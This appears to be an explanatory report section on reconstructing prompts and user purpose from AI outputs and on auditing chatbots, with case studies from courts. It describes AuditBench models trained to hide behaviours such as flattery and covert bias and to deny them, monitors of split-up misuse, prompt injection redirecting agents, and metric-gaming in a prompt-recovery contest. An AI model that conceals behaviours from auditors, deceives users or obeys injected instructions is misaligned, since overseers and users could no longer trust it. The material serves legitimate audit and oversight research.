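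In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models for practising this sort of investigation, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours. Some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, some promoted themselves, and some encouraged users to become emotionally attached. Their system prompt identified them only as PRISM-4, a model from a fictional company, so even a perfect reconstruction of it would not explain these behaviours.

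The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviours. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, question each one and make ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat. The most effective extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many openings, which the questioned model continued as plain text outside the chat format.

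Behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery, were much easier to find than those that depend on the situation. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. Outsiders would probably do worse than 35.5%, because Haiku could also change the target's system prompt, which users of a deployed product can't do. A stronger investigating model might do better.

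Another tool altered the target's internal calculations to make it more honest, but the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, so the investigator followed false leads.

An auditor can narrow down the cause of a chatbot's bias by comparing the chatbot with its base model. If the bias persists without the operator's prompt, it probably comes from the base model. If it disappears, the operator may have added an instruction, trained the model further or connected it to biased documents. The auditor would usually need the operator's records to tell which.

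### Publishing prompts and auditing them in private

If an operator publishes its prompt, outsiders can read the instructions and test their effects. Anthropic publishes a prompt for the Claude apps with instructions to be even-handed on political topics. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.7 on politically opposed requests, with and without this prompt. With the prompt, the score for consistent tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but consistent helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%, though an auditor who had only read the prompt might have expected a clear improvement.

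Most operators don't publish their prompts, so Lin and colleagues relied on six GitHub collections of leaked and published ones. A Claude model first marked passages that might protect or harm users. Trained annotators then checked these, and three experts all had to agree before calling an instruction problematic. Lin and colleagues found at least one problematic instruction in 34 of the 88 products (38.6%). One prompt told the model never to reveal that it was an AI. Another told it to use personal information about users without letting them know. Nearly all the products also had protective instructions, which were far more common than problematic ones.

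Leaked prompts are imperfect evidence of what a product uses. The collections' maintainers reported that they extract a prompt in several separate conversations to check that the model hasn't invented it. Lin and colleagues also looked for copies in other collections and found one for 50 of the 88 prompts, but only 22 of those 50 overlapped with their copy by more than 70%.

A genuine prompt can have a low overlap score. One copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, while another had 237,000 because it included descriptions of the model's tools. Even if the longer copy contained every word of the shorter one, their overlap score could not exceed 60%. High overlap doesn't prove authenticity, since one collection may have copied from another. Products whose prompts leak easily may also differ from those whose prompts don't.

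Lin and colleagues propose confidential audits as an alternative. Developers would submit their system prompts to independent auditors before releasing a product. The auditors would check for problems such as manipulation and conflicts of interest, then either certify the prompt or explain what the developer needs to fix. The public would see whether the product was certified but would not see the prompt. Keeping the prompt private would protect trade secrets and make the product harder to attack.

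Reading the prompt and testing the live chatbot reveal different things:

| What the auditor wants to find | Testing the live chatbot | Reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording | Rarely possible for long prompts | Possible if the text is genuine and complete |
| An instruction triggered by one word or topic | Possible only if the auditor tries it | Possible |
| The effect of an instruction | Possible, with a comparison that lacks the instruction | Not reliable |
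| Behaviour that comes from training | Possible, but the cause may be unclear | Not possible |
| A change made after the audit | Possible if it affects the answers tested | Possible only if the operator submits the new text |

xAI says somebody made the change to Grok's prompt without approval while the chatbot was already in use, so an audit before release would not have caught it. Auditors would need to keep testing the product after certifying it. They could regularly run the certified prompt on the same model and use a permutation test to check whether the public chatbot still gives similar answers.

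## From the prompt to the user's purpose

Even the exact prompt behind the fraudulent email would not reveal the user's purpose. The user could be a fraudster, a security trainer, a researcher studying how people respond to scams, or a novelist whose character falls for one.

Researchers call such requests dual-use. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) groups prompts on the same topic into sets of three: one benign, one malicious and one dual-use. Its annotators checked that the dual-use prompt could plausibly serve either a benign or a malicious purpose. A fraudster who expects a refusal has good reason to choose the dual-use wording.

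A user can also split a harmful task into requests that look harmless separately, such as a notice about a locked account, a login page and some code for sending email. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested automated monitors on simulated conversations of this kind. The best monitors distinguished harmful conversations from benign ones with an AUC of 0.95, but none was good at identifying when a conversation turned harmful. The monitors could follow the conversation as it developed, whereas someone who receives the email sees only one piece of the task.

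### The 3M expert witness

In January 2020, an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Dozens of homeowners sued 3M, which serviced the factory's gas detectors, and 3M hired a mechanical engineer as an expert witness. *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the engineer had used ChatGPT to write significant portions of his report.

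According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), the plaintiffs' side found out when one of their lawyers noticed that a related document, a five-page "citation overlay," looked machine-written. The engineer's deposition, his questioning under oath before the trial, stopped for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, which came to 350 pages.

*AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026) describes the main exchange. On 10 June, the engineer asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would defend 3M's standard of care and "show how 3M is 0% at fault". *US*, a short Irish Legal News item on the case, reports that he also asked it to show how his background was "well suited" to giving this opinion. ChatGPT produced a draft within 17 minutes. The draft began by describing the task neutrally, as evaluating whether 3M had met the applicable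 standard of care. It left legal fault to the court, but put 3M's "technical causative responsibility" at 0%.

Someone who read only the final report would have seen large parts of ChatGPT's first version unchanged, and would have known that 3M had paid for a report that cleared 3M. That is a reason for suspicion, but an honest expert who believed 3M was blameless would have reached the same conclusion. Inferring the prompt from the text would probably not have helped, because the draft described the task as a neutral evaluation. A likely reconstruction is "Evaluate whether 3M's technician met the standard of care," which gets the subject right but misses the most important instruction.

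The logs answered some questions and left others open:

| Question | From the report alone | With the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT write much of it? | Suspected from the style | Yes, as the engineer admitted at trial |
| Who introduced the 0% figure? | Unknown | The engineer, before ChatGPT wrote the draft |
| Did he know the equipment? | The report presented him as an expert | In doubt |
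| Did he believe that 3M was blameless? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did 3M ask for this conclusion? | Unknown | Unknown |

The doubt about his knowledge comes from another exchange, in which he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" The natural reading is that he didn't recognise it, but he could also have been checking whether ChatGPT would recognise the equipment.

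His request for a 0% finding is similarly ambiguous. He may have studied the evidence, concluded that 3M was not at fault, and wanted help writing this up. Or he may have started with the answer that suited his client and left the reasoning to ChatGPT. Notes or calculations from before 10 June could show whether he had formed an opinion before he made the request.

This order of events mattered in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, a 2025 product-liability case. In *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, Cooper, Harmon and Donato describe an expert who consulted ChatGPT only after finishing his report. The court allowed him to testify.

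3M's role is also unclear. The company tried to disqualify the engineer once his prompts were known, and Plagiarism Today takes this as a sign that 3M had not known how heavily he relied on ChatGPT. But 3M would have had the same reason to distance itself from him if it had known. The plaintiffs then called him as a witness. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million, which 3M is appealing. The verdict was about the explosion, so it doesn't settle what the engineer believed.

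### Evidence of purpose

Since the prompt is rarely enough, investigators combine it with other evidence, most of which they can't infer from an output:

| Evidence | What it may reveal | Can an output supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | A stated aim, a named victim, an instruction to hide something | Partly, but the exact words need a log |
| Sequence of requests | Whether harmless-looking pieces form a harmful whole | No, it needs logs |
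| Corrections after a refusal | Whether the user changed the task or only the explanation | No, it needs logs |
| Account history | Whether the request fits the user's usual work | No, it needs the provider's records |
| Use of the output | Who received it and what happened next | No, it needs evidence from outside the chat |

When a user explains a request only after a refusal, the explanation is easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write the bank email and the user replies that it is for staff training. The user may be a trainer who forgot to mention this or a fraudster who made it up. The next request can be more informative, because a trainer might ask for a page that tells employees which warning signs they missed, which a fraudster would not need.

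What someone did with the output is often the best evidence of the user's purpose, and an investigator can sometimes get it without the prompt. An email with a link to a fake login page is more likely to be fraud than a training exercise if it went to thousands of strangers, but the reverse is true if it went to the staff of a company that had ordered a test. Providers' misuse reports rely on outside evidence for the same reason.

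Even when a court orders disclosure, the record may have gaps. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes how, in May, a magistrate judge ordered the Conservation Law Foundation, which is suing Shell, to hand over the prompts its expert had used in preparing her report. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge has since held that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reviews are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. Such prompts can influence an opinion without leaving any words in the report, so text-based methods would have little chance of recovering them.

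### How accurately people and models infer purpose

Few studies measure how well anyone can infer a user's purpose, and some that appear to measure it measure something else. Despite its title, *Uncovering Hidden Intentions* (2024) is about recovering prompts. Give, Zaoral and Bruno had Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, answer about 9,000 instructions written by people, then trained the same model to predict the instructions from the answers. They rated 50 predictions from their best version and judged 60% correct or nearly so. They did not test how well people could do the same task.

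One example is an article that calls France the worst country in the world, and the recovered prompt is a request for exactly that. The user might have wanted propaganda, satire or practice for a debate. The method isn't designed to distinguish between these purposes.

To score guesses about purpose, researchers need to know the true purpose. *Seeing Through Deception* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigned the purpose in advance. It had GPT-4o play news creators with set aims and produce 12,000 examples by altering the caption or picture of real news items, either to mislead readers or to convey the same facts faithfully. Three graduate students compared 240 of the examples with the originals and judged whether each change could plausibly mislead a reader. Their combined answers matched the assigned labels for 99.2% of altered captions and 89.2% of altered pictures.

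The 14 models in the study did worse. The best average was 86.1% for captions and 69.2% for pictures, but these averages hide large differences in the kinds of error:

| Model and material | Subtle deception detected | Major deception detected | Honest items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, captions | 84.7% | 97.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, captions | 71.0% | 92.9% | 6.5% |
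| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 53.3% | 73.9% | 19.7% |

The two models had almost the same average on captions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly flagged more than three times as many honest ones. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The test also left out the difficult case of items that mislead by accident, so a model could score well without being able to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

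Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) came closer to the investigator's problem in *Paved with True Intents*. They selected 1,275 prompts that were hard for an automated classifier to label as safe or harmful. Annotators read each prompt without any other context, described what the user wanted, and judged whether the request was harmful. Their agreement on safe or harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator had called half the prompts harmful, this would mean that two annotators agreed on about 78% of them. The annotators' labels differed from the dataset's earlier labels for 28% of the prompts.

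Everyday purposes are easier to classify. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) classifies what users wanted from their first session on a chatbot platform. Other studies made finer distinctions. Annotators for *Working with AI* (2025) matched users' goals to a list of work activities, and those for *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) scored intent on five features.

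| What had to be inferred | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a first session | *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* | Between people, kappa 0.84; classifier matched people in 83.9% of 1,600 sessions |
| Work activities behind a request | *Working with AI* | Between people, kappa 0.41 to 0.58 |
| Five features of intent | *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* | Between people, kappa 0.08 to 0.25 |

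The studies used different material, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but agreement seems to fall as the question becomes more detailed. In the study of first sessions, most disagreements involved opening messages that were brief, ambiguous or had several aims. An investigator with a single short prompt faces much the same difficulty.

High agreement also doesn't prove the readers were right. Two people can make the same wrong guess about a stranger, and a classifier trained on their guesses would repeat it. None of these studies tested readers on real suspicious requests whose purpose somebody later established from other evidence, so nobody can give a reliable error rate for accusations based on a prompt. The rate would presumably be higher if the prompt were itself a reconstruction.

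### The case for inferring purpose and the case against

Ferrao and colleagues argue that safety systems need to account for what users are trying to achieve. A system that checks only wording can accept a harmful request presented as fiction and refuse a harmless one that contains an alarming word. Their classifiers made both errors. On the difficult prompts, 64% of one version's errors were harmful requests labelled safe, often because of the cover story. On a set of real conversations, the errors were more evenly split, and alarming words caused many false alarms.

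They also found that inferring purpose can help. They trained a model to state the user's intent before giving its verdict. Rewarding it for getting the intent right, as well as the verdict, raised its average F1 (which balances missed harmful requests against false alarms) from 81.8 to 83.6 on five other test sets. The improvement is small, but it supports their view that purpose is useful information, not just an explanation added afterwards.

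Purpose matters even more when an overseer must decide whom to hold responsible. A fraudster and a trainer may get the same email from a chatbot, and an overseer who ignored purpose would have to treat them alike. The 3M case is also a good argument for looking at prompts. Swift points out that people have long suspected commissioned reports of reaching the conclusions their clients want, but could seldom prove it. The engineer had to put his request in writing because a chatbot needs explicit instructions.

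The argument against such inferences is that they will lead to accusations against innocent people. Prompts are often short and carelessly written, and they leave out what the user already knows. A novelist, for example, has no reason to explain the plot in every request. Even trained annotators often disagree about difficult prompts, and harmful users are rare enough that a modest error rate could make most accusations false. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that automated judges disagree too. The judges in that study could at least rate a user's intent as unclear, an option any investigator should have.

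Inferring purpose from a prompt's wording also penalises people who write candidly. Swift expects people to move their requests off company accounts, or to ask a chatbot for five framings and pick one, which would leave no record of the answer they wanted. If he is right, prompts will reveal less about the people most worth investigating, while careless but innocent users will continue to write things that look bad.

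Much of the disagreement depends on the consequences of a mistake. The novelist can explain the scene and try again if a chatbot wrongly refuses them, but the damage is much harder to undo if an employer or prosecutor wrongly concludes that they are a fraudster. Inferring purpose from a conversation is reasonable for deciding how to answer it, but the measured error rates are too high, and the tests too artificial, to justify accusing a named person on that basis alone.

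*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes tracking what users have obtained over many conversations and relying less on what they say they want, which is easy to disguise. This would help detect a task split into pieces. But a security trainer preparing a realistic exercise could collect the same email, login page and code as a fraudster, so an investigator would still have to find out what the user did with them.

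## Testing a reconstruction and stating its strength

Most methods for inferring a prompt return an answer for any text, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose the investigator with the fraudulent email asks a chatbot what prompt produced it, and the chatbot suggests that someone requested an urgent bank message giving the customer 24 hours to respond. This is only a candidate prompt, and the investigator has to test it before anyone relies on it.

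### Running the candidate prompt

The investigator can give the candidate to the target model and see whether it writes a similar email. One run isn't enough, because sampling makes even the true prompt produce different emails. The investigator could generate 99 emails from the candidate, add the real one, and calculate each email's average similarity to the other 99. If the candidate is the true prompt, the real email has only a 1% chance of having the lowest average. If it does have the lowest, that is good evidence that the candidate or some other assumption, such as the model version, is wrong.

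A close match is much weaker evidence, because different prompts can give the same answer. In a simple example from *Solution Summary*, a competitor's account of a 2024 contest in prompt recovery, a general request to reword a sentence and a specific request to change "beautiful" to "cute" can produce the same new sentence. In a conclusive test, the true prompt would always pass and every other prompt would fail, two conditions that Skapars and colleagues write as equations. Comparing texts from a chatbot that samples its answers meets neither condition.

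In the tests by Suhail and colleagues, a close match between answers was a poor guide to how close the prompts were, as these cosine similarities show:

| Method | Reconstructed and real prompts | New and original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | 65.3 | 88.8 |
| Previous-token prediction | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| output2prompt, trained on only 400 prompts | 87.0 | 70.6 |

Someone who could see only the answers would have picked Reverse Prompt Engineering, whose prompts were the furthest from the real ones, and rejected this version of output2prompt, whose prompts were the closest. So a poor match isn't conclusive either, because a nearly correct prompt can still be wrong about the one detail that shapes the answer.

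Testing the details one at a time is often more useful. The investigator can remove the 24-hour deadline from the candidate prompt and generate 50 emails. If 30 of them set that deadline anyway, its presence in the real email is very weak evidence of what the sender asked for. If only one does, the deadline is about 50 times more likely to appear when the prompt requests it, assuming the model always includes a deadline it is told to include.

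### Comparing it with rivals

A candidate can look convincing just because nobody has tried another. The investigator should write down several rivals, including innocent ones. For example, the sender may have asked for a staff training exercise, or may have written the email themselves and asked the model to correct the spelling. The second possibility is easy to forget, and if it is true, almost none of the content came from the model.

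Software with access to the target model's weights can add up the log-probabilities of the email's tokens under each candidate prompt. If the totals are −412 and −418, the first candidate makes the email *e*⁶, or about 400, times more probable. Bayes' rule then combines this ratio with how plausible each prompt was beforehand. Prior plausibility matters because a prompt that contains the whole email and tells the model to repeat it will make the email more probable than almost any other prompt would.

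An investigator without access to the model's weights can compare two candidate prompts by generating emails from each and counting how many share chosen features of the real one. They might choose three features, such as the deadline, the lack of a customer's name and a link in the last line, then generate 200 emails from each candidate. If 60 emails from the first candidate have all three features and only six from the second do, the evidence favours the first by about ten to one. The investigator should choose the features before generating any emails, because anyone who compares the two sets for long enough will find some feature that supports the answer they already prefer.

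### Measuring the method's errors

The investigator also needs to know how often the method that produced the candidate makes mistakes. They can collect 100 prompts for emails of this kind, have the target model answer them, and run the method on the answers alone. Someone with no stake in the result should then compare each reconstruction with its real prompt and record errors separately for the subject, the names, the deadline and other details.

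If the method invented a deadline in 20 of the 100 cases, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. This is a 95% Wilson interval, which Skapars and colleagues also use for their success rates. Even with no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

The test is useful only if its outputs resemble the disputed one, which is hard to achieve when the investigator doesn't know what the real prompt looked like. Competitors in a large public contest had the same problem.

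### How generic prompts and nonsense scored well

In 2024, Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, ran a contest called LLM Prompt Recovery. Competitors received original texts with versions rewritten by Google's Gemma model, and had to work out the instruction behind each rewrite. payanotty's *LLM_Prompt_Recovery* (2024), a competitor's slides in Japanese, shows the only example the organisers provided, in which the instruction was to turn a description of the contest into a sea shanty.

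Competitors therefore had to make their own practice data. payanotty took passages from Wikipedia, had ChatGPT write instructions for them and had Gemma carry these out. But methods that did well on this data didn't reliably do well in the contest, and payanotty gave up on training a model. *Solution Summary* reports the same problem. According to payanotty, the twelfth-place team dealt with this by submitting generic prompts to the contest and building practice data on which those prompts got similar scores. *Prompt Recovery Challenge*, another competitor's page, describes a similar filter that removed about 99.5% of the generated data. An investigator has no leaderboard to check against, so they could easily practise on the wrong kind of prompt without finding out.

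The contest scored each guess by its similarity to the real instruction, using a form of cosine similarity based on a model called sentence-t5-base. The author of *Solution Summary* reports these scores on the public leaderboard:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on publicly shared data | 0.60 |
| A model trained on the competitor's own data | 0.62 |
| The same generic prompt for every text | 0.63 |
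| Guesses from four trained models, joined together | 0.64 |
| The same joined guesses plus the generic prompt | 0.66 |

The generic prompt began "Please improve this text using the writing style" and went on, in equally clumsy English, about keeping the meaning and changing the tone. It did not depend on the text, yet it scored higher than several models that took the text into account. For comparison, *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports that its team scored 0.657 and finished 0.059 behind the winners, so the winning score was about 0.72. The team says it also appended generic prompts "to game the metric".

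Geometry helps explain why this works. Suppose two equally likely prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Guessing one of them scores 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8. A text whose arrow points halfway between them scores 0.89 against either, although nobody would have typed it. payanotty suspects that joining several guesses had a similar effect, because the scoring model averages the numbers for all the tokens. Competitors could also refine a generic prompt by trial and error, since according to *Solution Summary* there were about 2,000 of them, each with five submissions a day.

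In a post that payanotty quotes, the winning team said that adding a string of nonsense to a guess could raise its score by up to 0.05. Most of the string was "lucrarea", a Romanian word for "the work", repeated without spaces. In one version of the scoring model, repeating a special marker that ends a text raises the cosine similarity between prompts. The contest used another version, which treated that marker as ordinary characters, so the team searched for a string that the model represented in nearly the same way as the marker. The gain was larger than the gap in score between the generic prompt and the best model trained on public data.

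A reconstruction's similarity score should be compared with the score a fixed guess gets on the same outputs. For the bank email, the fixed guess might be "Write a professional email." If it scores 0.63 and the reconstruction method averages 0.64, the method has added almost nothing. Checking the scores with a second model or reading the reconstructions would probably expose tricks like the winning string.

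*Solution Summary* argues that the organisers should have measured how well a recovered prompt predicts the rewritten text, even though this takes more computation. This would have been fairer to competitors whose guess differed from the real instruction but explained the text equally well. It would probably also have made the winning string useless. But searches guided only by likelihood also find nonsense prompts, so people would still have needed to read what the methods produced.

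### What weakens a result

Most published tests use unedited answers to a single short prompt, from a model the researchers chose. Real outputs often differ from these in several ways at once, and researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these differences.

Human editing can remove the most useful evidence. Gemma's answer in the Kaggle example opens with "Here is your shanty", which nearly reveals the instruction, but a person would probably delete that line before using the text. Editing can also add misleading evidence. Suppose the model wrote "your bank" and the fraudster replaced this with the name of a real bank. A candidate prompt that names the bank might give that name a probability of 0.9, while the true prompt, which doesn't, gives it 0.001. The edit would then favour the wrong candidate by 900 to one. *Iteration 07 pause and analysis*, by the same author as *Solution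 Summary*, considers choosing prompts by likelihood but raises the concern that somebody had processed the contest's outputs after Gemma wrote them. To guard against misleading edits, an investigator can leave out each sentence in turn and check whether the same candidate still wins.

Using the wrong model makes the reconstructed wording much less accurate, and the usual scores may not show this. On answers from Llama 2, the inverter that Suhail and colleagues built for Qwen3 kept nearly all of its cosine similarity, but its ROUGE-L score for shared word order fell from 67 to 33. They saw the same pattern with answers from GPT-4o, where the exact wording was much less accurate but the meaning was fairly well preserved. An investigator who isn't sure of the model should repeat the comparison with each plausible one and report the result only if it stays the same. Providers also update and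 retire models, so it may be impossible to repeat a test a year later. It makes sense to run the tests early and save every output.

Text from a long conversation, like a picture built up over several requests, may have no single prompt to find. The sender might have asked for a notice about a locked account, then told the model to shorten it, then to make it sound more urgent. Long inputs are also harder to recover. Even with full logits, the search method of Skapars and colleagues exactly recovered few ten-token inputs, and a conversation can run to thousands of tokens.

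Retrieved documents make it hard to tell where a detail came from. If the email contains the bank's real telephone number, the sender may have typed it into the prompt, or the model may have found it on the bank's website. To test a candidate properly, the investigator would have to give the model the same page as it was that day. An archived copy at least shows whether the number was on the page.

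An agent is a model that carries out tasks using other software, and its user may have written only a tiny part of its prompt. The rest consists of search results, files, error messages and program output. Some of that text can contain instructions from a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that opens a web page containing such instructions might send a harmful message that its user never wanted. Even an investigator who reconstructed the harmful instruction perfectly would then blame the wrong person, unless they also found out where in the prompt it appeared.

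None of the studies of text inversion described here measured how much human editing, long conversations, retrieved documents or tool results reduce accuracy. An investigator can measure this effect by adding these conditions to their own test, for example by having colleagues edit the 100 practice emails before running the method on them.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

A test can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a company uses inferred prompts to screen texts for harmful instructions. Its test catches 90% of the outputs that came from such instructions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. One output in 200 is harmful. Among 20,000 outputs, the results would be:

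| Instructions behind the output | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not harmful | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 18,915 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 flagged outputs, or about 8%, came from harmful instructions. The test is still useful for deciding what to look at first, since a flagged output is about 17 times more likely to be harmful than an average one. But the company would be wrong about 11 times out of 12 if it treated each flag as proof.

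A flag from the same test is much more reliable when harmful outputs are common. If half of the outputs in a batch are harmful, perhaps because they all came from accounts already linked to fraud, about 95% of the flagged outputs will be harmful. An investigator should therefore say why they examined this output. Its score is much weaker evidence if they picked the output from a large collection because of that score than if they tested it because a victim complained.

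A second test with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. It would flag 81 of the 90 harmful outputs and about 50 of the other 995, so 62% of the outputs flagged twice would be harmful. But two methods that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower. Evidence from outside the text, such as a payment record, is a better second test.

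The company would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.45% for half of the flags to be right after a single test. It could not confirm a rate that low with a small trial. If the test flagged none of 100 harmless outputs, the true rate could still be 3%, and then only 13% of the flags would be right.

### Reporting the result

Once the tests are done, the investigator should report the wording, the substance and the purpose as separate claims, because the evidence for each is different. An overall statement such as "the reconstruction is 85% accurate" hides this, and readers will tend to apply the figure to whichever part interests them. For the bank email, a report might look like this:

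| Claim | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The sender typed these words | Many wordings produce similar emails | Not established |
| The sender asked for a bank's warning about a locked account | This request explained the email far better than the rivals tried, on both models that could have written it | Probable, unless the sender supplied a draft |
| The sender asked for a 24-hour deadline | The model set this deadline in 30 of 50 emails without any request for it | Undetermined |
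| The sender meant to defraud someone | Neither the email nor the candidate prompt settles this | Needs other evidence |

The report should also list the models and settings, the measured error rates, any assumptions the investigator had to make, and all the rival candidates, including those the method produced but the investigator didn't choose.

### A recreated prompt in a Beijing court

A Chinese copyright case shows how a court reacted to a prompt recreated from the output. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* describes the ruling, which the court announced on 16 September 2025. Zhou, a content creator, reported using AI software to make a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" during a partnership with a Beijing technology company, and posting it in a group chat. Zhou later found the company using the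 picture in its promotions and sued for damages and a public apology. The company replied that it and Zhou had chosen the material and the prompts together.

In 2023 the same court had recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, so Zhou's claim had some chance. But Zhou had to show original creative effort and had no records of how the picture was made, so during the lawsuit Zhou went back to the same software and tried to recreate the process.

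The court rejected this "after-the-fact simulation". It found that Zhou had used a software function that writes descriptions of pictures. The result described the finished pendant but had no demonstrated link to the original commands. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* adds that the court found the recreations inadequate and not consistent or comparable with the original process. The company won, and an appeal court upheld the ruling.

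Judge Wang Yanjie explained afterwards that the ordinary burden of proof applies, meaning whoever makes a claim has to provide the evidence. Generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so a court has to look at what the person contributed. Creators can show this with their prompts, sketches, earlier versions, and records of what they selected and changed. The judge advised them to keep this material as they work.

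Part of this reasoning applies beyond copyright, for example to disputes over who devised a marketing campaign or wrote a threatening letter. Anyone who had the picture, including the company, could have produced the same description. A prompt inferred from an output alone can't show which of two people wrote the original, because both can make the same inference. A more accurate method would not have helped Zhou's case, because even the exact prompt, recovered from the picture, would not have shown who typed it or how many versions they tried.

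Other parts depend on the circumstances. Zhou was claiming a right and could have kept records, while a fraud investigator never had any. The court was judging creative effort, which is mostly a matter of process, so the claim failed without a record of that process. An investigator who wants to know only what a message was about needs less evidence. Neither account suggests that the court excluded reconstructions in general, although Linklaters expects courts to reject them in similar cases.

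A reconstruction may be more useful to someone who only has to raise a doubt. If a prosecutor argues that an email's 24-hour deadline shows a plan to frighten the victim, the defence could run a harmless request 50 times and show that the model usually adds the deadline without being asked. The defence would only need evidence that an innocent prompt would have had the same result, which is much easier than identifying the real prompt.

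### The proposed American rule

American federal courts have no specific rule for evidence such as an inverted prompt. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI tools, are reliable, but it doesn't cover other witnesses. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. An officer might similarly paste the bank email into a chatbot and tell the jury what prompt it suggested.

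A proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the standards for expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee responsible for the evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) reports that some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

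In May 2026, the committee revised the text but decided not to move it forward because it wanted to hear from technology experts first. It scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rule instead, so that courts would treat what an AI system "told" a witness much like what another person told them. Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence, and Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*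 that the province's committee expected to have the text in November.

The revised Rule 707 is still a good guide to what a judge would want to know, because its main requirements are the same ones that experts already have to meet. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily take an expert, and the other side would have to get notice beforehand. The committee's explanatory note lists what judges would usually consider:

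| Point in the committee's note | What it would mean for an inverted prompt |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs are sufficient and the training data representative | The investigator would need the full output, good evidence of which model wrote it, and an inverter trained on similar prompts |
| Whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances | A test on bank emails with known prompts would count for more than a published score on short instructions |
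| What records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce the output | The investigator would have to save the model versions, the settings and all the candidates |
| Whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the other side have access to it | Most published scores come from a method's own developers, so this would often be a weak point |
| Whether the other side knows enough about how and why the process works | An expert would have to explain the method and disclose its errors |

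The last point would be a problem for trained inverters, since nobody can say exactly why one produced a particular word. The note says courts should usually reject a process that nobody can explain, but that an expert can overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate in validation studies. No published study gives such a rate for real emails from a current commercial model.

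Evidence that met these requirements would reach a jury, but its conclusion could still be false. A judge might well consider the screening test described earlier reliable, because it wrongly flags only 5% of harmless outputs. But if the prosecution had found the defendant by running that test on 20,000 texts, about 92% of its flags would be wrong. The defence would need to explain this to the jury, because the draft's list of considerations omits how common harmful outputs are.

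A saved prompt may not be genuine. Courts currently admit an item if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is, and a forged screenshot of a chat might meet this fairly low standard. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for alleged AI forgeries and is holding it in reserve. The party alleging the forgery would first have to produce evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee sees no urgent need for the rule, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfakes. The draft covers only fakes made with generative AI, so it would not apply to a chat that somebody had altered by hand.

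## Privacy, access to logs and safeguards

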